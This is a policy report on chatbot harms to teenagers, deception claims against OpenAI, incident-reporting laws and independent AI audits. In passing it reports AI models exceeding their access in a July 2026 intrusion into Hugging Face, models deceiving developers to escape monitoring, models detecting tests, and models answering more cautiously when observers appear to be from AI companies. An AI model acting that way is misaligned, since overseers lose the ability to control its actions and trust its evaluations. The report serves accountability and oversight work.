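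OpenAI's public replies have mostly described safeguards. After Florida sued, the company said that it had "built safety for minors directly into our products", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). In October it said that many other AI products lacked its age-specific protections and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These statements may be true, but they don't show how often the safeguards work. The argument that no system can be perfect could help OpenAI in court if reasonable consumers understand "safe" to allow for occasional failures, but it would help much less if OpenAI knew of frequent failures that consumers didn't expect.

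OpenAI has given a fuller legal defence in private cases over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow suing over the attack argues in court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The argument that it couldn't have known helps OpenAI less against a state's deception claim, which concerns what the company told consumers rather than what it could have foreseen about one user.

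Florida's case has so far centred on which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count depended on the federal children's privacy law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The choice of court could matter a great deal. New Mexico kept a similar case against Meta in state court and won a $375 million jury penalty, followed by a $567 million order in August 2026.

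On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI misrepresenting the product's safety, reliability and accuracy while the case continues (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). If the court agreed, OpenAI would have to check every public statement on those subjects against the product's behaviour. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on that request or decided, in any of the nine cases, whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive.

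### Is a behaviour specification a promise?

Florida mentions OpenAI's Model Spec only to help argue that a Florida court has jurisdiction over the company's non-profit parent, which the state says publishes it. The state doesn't include the Model Spec in its list of alleged misrepresentations. No court appears to have decided whether a company deceives consumers if its model violates the specification the company published.

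One argument for treating a specification as a promise is that companies publish specifications so the public will know what to expect and trust the product as a result. Another is that some passages are specific enough to rely on. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business that built the app has instructed it otherwise. A parent who reads that could reasonably expect it to happen. A third argument is that if nobody can hold a company to its specification, a careless company can publish the same commitments as a careful one.

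Companies can reply that a specification describes how a model *should* behave rather than how it does. Training makes behaviour more or less likely but can't guarantee it. OpenAI cautioned in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not match the text. Few consumers read either document before choosing a chatbot, so it may be hard to show that a particular sentence misled them.

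Another objection to liability is that if every departure from a specification could bring a penalty, companies would publish vaguer specifications or none. Outside testers would then lose their best list of things to test.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision makes the Model Spec look more like a statement of aims. The Model Spec now follows five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026): faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That may well produce better replies, but it makes compliance harder to measure, because reviewers can more easily agree on whether a reply broke a formatting rule than on whether it showed enough care.

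The revision keeps boundaries that neither users nor businesses can override, and those still read like commitments. Testers also have to check each conversation against the edition in force at the time. A reply from September 2026 may have broken a rule that OpenAI retired in October, or met a rule that OpenAI has since made stricter.

The best approach is to judge a specification sentence by sentence and look at how the company uses it. "We want our model to care about users" is an aim, but if an advertisement tells parents that the chatbot follows its published safety rules, the company has made a factual claim about all those rules and needs evidence for it. If a company relies on its specification as a disclosure, for example under the FTC's draft policy on AI systems with undisclosed objectives, it would struggle to argue in another case that consumers never read the document.

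Even a published aim can be deceptive if the company isn't pursuing it. Suppose a company publishes a specification that its model should not encourage emotional dependence, but trains the model by rewarding replies that bring lonely users back. The company couldn't defend the statement by calling it an aim, because its training records would show that it was pursuing a different one. By contrast, a company that tests whether its model encourages dependence, finds that 0.03% of replies do, and works to reduce that share has good evidence that it is pursuing its published aim.

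### Bans on false safety statements

Two states have passed laws governing what AI developers say about the most dangerous risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not make false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

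Under SB 53, the commitments in these frameworks are promises rather than aims, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law even if it has said nothing false about it. Suppose a framework commits the company to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The check is whether each model has a test report dated before its release. One missing report would be a violation, whereas one bad reply about a teenager's feelings is weak evidence that a company isn't pursuing a general aim.

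The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. To rely on this exemption, a developer should keep the evidence it had when it made the statement, as advertisers do to substantiate their claims. Unlike ordinary deception law, the ban on false statements doesn't depend on misleading a consumer, so a false statement to journalists or legislators could also violate it.

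These rules don't cover most of the harms in the states' lawsuits. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control. That definition would exclude a false "safe for teens" claim but might cover a false claim that a company's agents can't escape their test environment.

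New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also penalises false statements, with up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Both laws could apply to misleading accounts of test results. For example, a developer might announce that its model had passed a test for dangerous behaviour without disclosing that the model had identified most of the conversations as tests. The announcement could be literally true and still mislead.

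## Meeting standing duties to report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the two state laws that ban false statements about catastrophic risk, also require AI developers to report certain incidents without waiting for a regulator to ask. Other laws require annual reports, risk assessments or notices to parents. Few of these requirements cover the harms in the states' lawsuits. In December 2026, a company that learns that an American teenager has harmed herself after weeks of chats with its AI product will usually have no duty to tell any authority.

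The table lists the main duties, with a start date for those not yet in force.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Each year from 1 July 2027 | Yearly, with no fixed day | Number of crisis referrals, and suicide protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages |
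| California's Adam's Law, from 1 July 2027 | Operators that allow children | Knowledge of a child's death or serious self-harm | As soon as practicable | Notice of what happened | A parent | $15,000 per affected child |
| New York's companion laws | No one | None | None | None | None | $15,000 a day, or $25,000 per violation under the law starting 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Date, short description and why it qualifies | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
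| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Much the same as SB 53 | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (start date under revision) | Providers | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Initial report, then an investigation | National market surveillance authority | Set nationally |
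| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Harm, chain of events and response | The EU's AI Office | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines designated as very large | Each year, and before risky new features | Yearly | Risk assessment, safeguards and audit | European Commission | 6% of global turnover |
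| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, and search services | Risk assessment, and any significant change | Before the change | Risks of illegal content and harm to children | Own records, with copies to Ofcom from the largest services | 10% of global revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Providers | A user states an intention to commit suicide | Promptly | Warning about the user | Guardian or emergency contact | Set by other laws |

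### California's annual report on suicide

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to report how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the preceding calendar year. The operator must also describe its protocols for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The first reports are due in 2027 and will cover referrals made in 2026. An operator that hasn't been counting since January 2026 will have to reconstruct the figure from its logs.

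The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define them or require operators to report their measurements. An operator could start from an established clinical scale and check its classifier against clinicians' labels. It should keep the instructions and results, because a user's lawyer may later ask what evidence the method was based on. Measurement also raises privacy concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may process and retain sensitive mental health information as a result.

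According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular outside audits. The first count would have added little, because a product that shows a helpline whenever its classifier detects suicidal ideation would report nearly the same number for detections and helpline referrals. The second count would have been much more useful, because it describes the chatbot's behaviour.

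The final law also says the report may include "only the information listed". An operator that made 20,000 referrals can't use the report to explain that it has ten million users, or that it changed its classifier in June. It would have to publish that context elsewhere. The state will post data from the reports online, where readers may well compare operators by their number of referrals, which rises both when an operator has more users and when it watches more closely for cases to refer.

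Enforcement of the reporting duty looks weak because only a person who has suffered an injury can sue under SB 243, and a missing report to a state office rarely injures anyone. The attorney general might be able to use California's unfair competition law, which can treat a breach of another law as an unfair practice.

Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's rules for known minors but leaves the annual report in place. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), another law he signed that day also amends SB 243, so operators should check the amended text before they file.

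From July 2027, Adam's Law will also require an operator to tell parents if it knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). That phrase could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations or that the conversations led to it. Under the first reading, a mother's email about her daughter's injury might not trigger the duty. A careful operator would treat the duty as applying in both situations.

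The operator must notify a parent if practicable, and must keep the relevant conversations and the child's account for at least three years. It doesn't have to tell the state, but the attorney general may still learn of the case through a complaint channel that the law requires the office to open by January 2028.

### New York's companion laws

New York requires operators of AI companions to have a crisis protocol but not to report how well it works. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. An operator therefore has good reason to keep evidence that its protocol works.

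A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe" features for minors and for users whose age the company hasn't checked. It takes effect on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state must run a website for public complaints (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*). Regulators will therefore hear first from parents and users, who usually have one set of screenshots and can't tell how common the problem is.

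Ten other states have passed similar laws, most of which take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that all twelve require crisis protocols. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a way to escalate repeated or severe cases, so operators there need to recognise when several alarming messages come from the same person. Under Colorado's proposed rules, the attorney general would consider how well a company had tested, monitored and documented some of its safeguards for minors. Records of this work could matter more in an investigation than anything the company has to file.

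### What counts as an incident

SB 53 was written to address catastrophes, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three types of critical safety incident under it: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

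The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models shows how narrow the first three types are. If it killed or injured nobody and caused well under $1 billion in damage, it would count only under the test for deception. That would depend on what the models did to OpenAI's own controls, which outsiders can't easily find out.

The RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A report must include the date, a short and plain description, and the reasons the event qualifies, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer could prepare one form for both states and work to New York's deadline. New York's new AI office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard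 for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a single federal report might eventually be enough.

Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include AI malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

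Most companion chatbots probably aren't high-risk systems under the Act. The high-risk list includes systems that recognise emotions, but only from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. A product could therefore be high-risk if it infers sadness from a teenager's tone of voice, but not for inferring it from her typed words. Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for collecting and analysing data on performance after release. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list. Companies should confirm which date now applies.

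Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives them 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, expressly including mental health, and 10 days to report a death. Signatories also commit to sending updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers that haven't signed have to show that they comply in some other way.

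The incident report required under this code is the one in the table most likely to cover a chatbot user's self-harm. The reporting duty falls on the model's developer, so a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may not have to report. The developer may not hear about the injury unless its contract requires the app company to tell it.

### Slow harms such as growing dependence

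An incident report needs an event and a date, but harm that develops gradually may have neither. For example, a boy might talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day in September and four hours a day in December, and stop seeing his friends in between. If a psychiatrist diagnosed serious harm to his mental health in January, the EU code could apply, but no other incident definition in the table clearly would.

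Periodic risk assessments are better suited to this kind of harm. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess serious negative effects on users' physical and mental wellbeing, and its preamble mentions designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions. This requirement applies to services the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. A companion app with two million users would not have these duties, which start four months after designation.

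The Act can also apply to a chatbot built into a platform that is already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding its chatbot, Grok, to its service in the EU. A risk assessment dated before the launch would be the obvious evidence to ask for.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that children are likely to use to consider how their features affect how much time children spend on them, and what risks follow. But the Act was written for search engines and services where users share content. It covers an app where people publish characters for others to chat with, but may not cover a private chatbot that doesn't share content or search the web. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties might not cover dependence, which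 can develop without any illegal content.

China's approach is the most direct. The draft rules that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when they detect extreme emotions or addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The obvious objection is that companies would have to monitor the feelings of everyone who uses their products. Providers would also have to submit a safety assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Details may have changed since the draft, so providers should work from the current Chinese text.

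California will soon require something similar before release. Under Adam's Law, the risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable and severe psychological or emotional harm to children. The operator must repeat the assessment when it substantially modifies the chatbot, but a child can become dependent on a chatbot that hasn't changed.

A company can fill the gap with an internal trigger for review. It might review any account registered to a minor whose daily use has tripled within eight weeks to more than two hours, and who mentions missing school or avoiding friends. If 2,000 accounts met that test in a month, reviewers could read a random 100 and record how many seem to involve harm, which would give the next risk assessment a figure for dependence. The company should also help the users it identifies.

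New York's new law could make it harder for companies to connect warning signs across conversations. According to Bot Mutiny, the law bans, among other features, the use of information about a user's health or wellbeing from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. It makes sense to stop a chatbot from using what a child once confided to seem like a friend. But if the ban also covers safety systems, a company couldn't link a worrying message on Monday with another on Friday. Adam's Law avoids this problem because its definition of conversational memory excludes information needed for a child's safety.

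### One teenager's case under each law

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to the "safe for teens" chatbot every night for six weeks. She mentions suicide 12 times, and the chatbot refers her to a helpline nine times. On 10 December she harms herself and spends two nights in hospital. Her mother emails screenshots to the company on 14 December. The company itself trained the underlying model, which is one of the most powerful. The table shows what the company would have to do, depending on where she lives and whether this happens in 2026 or 2027.

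| Where she lives | Law | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243 | Count nine referrals in the report due in 2027 | Count nine referrals in the report due in 2028 |
| California | Adam's Law | Nothing | Notify a parent as soon as practicable, and keep the chats for at least three years |
| California or New York | SB 53 or RAISE Act | Nothing, because this is not a catastrophic risk or, on an ordinary reading, a loss of control | The same |
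| New York | Companion laws | No report, but the attorney general could ask about the three missed referrals | The same, plus questions about banned features |
| Germany | AI Act and code of practice | Initial report to the AI Office by 29 December | The same |
| Germany | Digital Services Act | If the service is designated, consider the case in the next yearly assessment | The same |
| UK | Online Safety Act | If the service is covered, check whether its risk assessment is still right | The same |
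| China | Draft rules | If these apply, have a person take over the chat and contact her guardian when she first states her intention | The same |

The Chinese draft would require someone to act weeks before the injury. California would receive only the number of referrals, nine, and no report of the three times the chatbot failed to give a helpline. If she had died, the European reporting deadline would be 24 December.

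The 15 days run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which in this case is probably when it receives the mother's email. If a support worker files the email under "general feedback" and nobody reads it until January, the company will miss the deadline. The company should send every complaint that mentions self-harm or death to its reporting team on the day the complaint arrives. The team can submit the basic facts first and examine the six weeks of chats afterwards.

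The company should preserve the chats in 2026 too. Adam's Law doesn't yet require this, but a lawsuit is now reasonably foreseeable. If the company deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days, the earliest chats are already gone.

### Do reports become paperwork?

Critics worry that companies will spend their time filling in forms without making children safer. Ambrose made a similar complaint about the patchwork of state chatbot bills. AI incident reporting is too new for anyone to know whether the critics are right, but regulators have run comparable schemes for medical devices and driverless cars long enough to show what works.

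Medical devices provide the best evidence that reports can reveal a harm that develops slowly. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. A report is not an admission that the device was to blame. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between breast implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, which usually appears years after surgery. By July 2019 it knew of 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide. At least 481 of the cases involved implants made by Allergan, and the company recalled its textured implants at the FDA's request.

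That took eight years, even though the cancer was rare and distinctive enough for a few hundred reports to stand out. Loneliness and self-harm are common among teenagers who never use chatbots, so a few hundred reports about a chatbot would be much weaker evidence without a comparison group.

Manufacturers also report late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) examined more than four million reports, most of them about device malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths. Manufacturers filed about 71% of the reports on time, but took over six months after learning of the event to file about 9%. A deadline therefore does little unless someone checks the date of each report against the date of the original complaint.

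The driverless car scheme shows that a company can report promptly and still mislead regulators. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report left out the dragging. The company later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In that case, there was video of the crash and other authorities were also investigating. With a private chat, the company may hold the only complete record, so regulators should be able to compare a sample of its reports with the conversations themselves.

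Like California's count of crisis referrals, the crash figures aren't adjusted for how much each company's product is used. The safety agency warns that they don't account for how many vehicles a company operates or how far those vehicles travel. Companies whose cars automatically send back crash data may also report more crashes than companies that rely on drivers' complaints.

By these standards, SB 243's report is the closest to mere paperwork, because it describes no individual cases and doesn't measure failures. Reports under SB 53 describe actual events, but they are confidential, and the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year. Confidentiality protects security details and trade secrets, but it also prevents outside researchers from spotting patterns that officials have missed, which the FDA's public database allows them to do. A better report on chatbots would give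 the number of users in crisis, the number of those who received an inadequate reply, and a short anonymous account of each death or serious injury. A company that already measures these things could produce such a report in a few days.

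## Having the evidence checked by someone independent

To check what a company says about private chats, an outsider usually has to examine its logs, test its live product or question its staff.

### Who can check what

| Verifier | Usual access | Can establish | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Whether the company's figures and procedures are sound | Anything outside the agreed scope |
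| Academic researcher | The public product, and chats that users donate | New kinds of harm, and effects on users | How common the harm is |
| Government testing body | Models before release, by agreement | Dangerous abilities and security flaws | Ordinary use after release |
| Regulator with undercover accounts | The live product | What an account with a known age receives | How many real users receive the same |
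| Whistleblower | Internal documents and first-hand knowledge | What the company knew, and when | Whatever the person never saw |
| Litigant | The user's own chats, and whatever a court orders | What happened to one user, and what staff wrote about the risk | Users who didn't sue |

Outside auditors could see the most evidence, but few have looked at ordinary conversations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators get only the access that any customer has. It names a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as one of the first real audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, so the review doesn't show how Claude treats a lonely teenager.

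Academic researchers often depend on data that the company has chosen for them. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't determine. An Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, found the error by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published. Facebook called it a mistake, but researchers had already been relying on the data.

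Government testers have found serious flaws in real products. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. They could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, because they struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. Government testers have also concentrated on security and dangerous capabilities. Tests before release can't show how a product behaves after weeks of use, for example with a teenager who chats with it every night.

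Undercover accounts are a better way to check independently how a product behaves, if the investigators are patient. Before New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, its investigators opened accounts in the names of invented children aged 14 or younger. The state alleged that these accounts received sexual material and messages from adults. Meta couldn't argue that the state had misread its logs, because the investigators had seen the product themselves. A jury later penalized Meta, but the accounts were only part of the evidence, and they couldn't show how many real children had the same experience.

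Whistleblowers can reveal documents that a regulator didn't know to request. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal material. One slide about Instagram read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who had already reported such issues. The slide was still good evidence of what Facebook's researchers had told the company, but a poor estimate of harm among all teenage girls.

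An employee who reports a chatbot's effect on teenagers may have less protection than one who reports a catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who disclose catastrophic dangers, so an employee worried about self-harm among teenagers would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. In their December 2025 letter, the state attorneys general asked companies to provide ways to raise concerns, including anonymously, and to test that they work.

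Litigants can combine one person's chats with the company's own records. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT after his death and sued OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which bears on what the company could have known at the time. OpenAI replied that the parents had quoted selectively and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, and checking what ChatGPT said at the worst moments requires the full record.

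A regulator often needs several of these sources for one allegation. If the "safe for teens" chatbot engages in sexual role-play with an undercover account, the regulator still needs logs to find out how often this happens and internal messages to find out whether anyone knew.

### How independent is the auditor?

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep it happy. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and they recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the rules would also restrict them.

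An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still have personal ties to them. METR, which says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers, investigated the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small. That is a fair explanation, but it is also a reason to publish such ties before the work starts.

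A company that can choose among auditors can get a flattering result even if all of them are honest. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of crisis conversations, and each auditor tests 200 of them. Any one auditor has about a 6% chance of finding a failure rate of 2.5% or lower. If the company hires four and publishes only the best result, that chance rises to about 23%. A regulator should therefore ask whether the company commissioned any other audits, including unfinished ones.

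The choice of questions matters as much. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai's company sells AI audits and could gain from stricter standards, but the problem is real. An auditor hired to check whether a crisis filter works as designed may never ask whether the design misses indirect wording. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to set their own measures and widen the scope when they find a problem.

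The right to publish is harder to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. A total ban on redactions would go too far, since a report might contain instructions for evading a safeguard or a child's medical history. A better rule would require the company to mark each redaction, give the reason and let a regulator read the full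 version.

Critics also worry that evaluators who work in a company's office will befriend its staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every few months would reduce that risk, though each new team would have to learn the systems.

An auditor's access limits what it can conclude. With only a test interface, it can judge the model's replies but may miss the effect of the product's filters and memory. With accounts on the live product, it can test what users get. It needs the logs to estimate how often something happens, and staff interviews to find out why. Chiodo says giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people.

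Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to make these limits clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which reflects the best of current practice, for all developers of advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible. If a company advertises itself as "independently audited" without giving a level or an equivalent description, parents learn very little from the claim.

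Even an auditor with good access may see different behaviour from what ordinary users see. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but auditors should still use ordinary accounts and avoid identifying themselves.

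### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

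In December the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in a White House statement.

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic standards for the controls into effect, and try to have independent board members check that it is keeping to the accord |

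The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would check. Stan found no date by which the auditors must finish. Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Some of the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in 2023 also called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do it, O'Brien and Miller reported at the time.

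The scope is also a poor fit for consumer harm. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. In December the White House emphasised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The accord also covers "alignment", which an ambitious auditor could read as including sycophancy, but nothing published so far requires that. A favourable audit in 2027 might contain no evidence about teenagers, delusions or engagement.

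A year earlier, the state attorneys general had made requests that dealt more directly with how AI products behave in use. Besides audits open to regulators, they wanted regular child-safety impact assessments shared with auditors and regulators. They also asked companies to let outside researchers publish without company approval, which would be a stronger safeguard than anything announced under the accord. But their letter specifies that researchers get access before release, so a company could fully meet that request without showing them any real conversations.

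A badly designed audit requirement can achieve little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change much. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so a missing report didn't prove a violation.

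Better standards may come from industry, legislation or public oversight. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Brundage and colleagues propose adding a public body that could inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation, as a US board already does for the auditors of listed companies.

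### Researcher access and safe harbours

Since October 2025, researchers have been able to use the EU's Digital Services Act to apply to a national regulator for non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator approves them, so the company can't choose who studies its data. Their research must concern risks across the EU, including harm to minors and to mental health, or the measures against those risks.

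A team could use this route to study how a chatbot built into a designated platform responds to teenagers in crisis, but not to study a small companion app, which wouldn't be designated. The law also gives researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing that access.

Researchers in the United States have no general right of this kind, and they may break a company's rules by collecting evidence themselves. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to share the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the project broke its rules and endangered privacy. A researcher who poses as a 13-year-old on a chatbot, as ParentsTogether Action's testers did, may also break the chatbot's terms of service.

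A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The second commitment is needed too, because a team that loses its accounts halfway through a study can't finish it, even if nobody sues. Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers and developers to adopt targeted protection for auditors who follow established good practice. The requirement to follow good practice is meant to stop auditors from escaping liability for harms such as leaking patients' conversations.

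A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal law. Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children could create illegal material. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers do this testing legally. For text conversations, a workable safe harbour might require researchers to register their plans, use no real children, stop once they have shown the failure, and tell the company promptly about any immediate danger.

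### Common faults in submitted evidence

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An average hides extremes | One figure for all users, with no percentiles | The 95th and 99th percentiles, and results for the worst-affected users |
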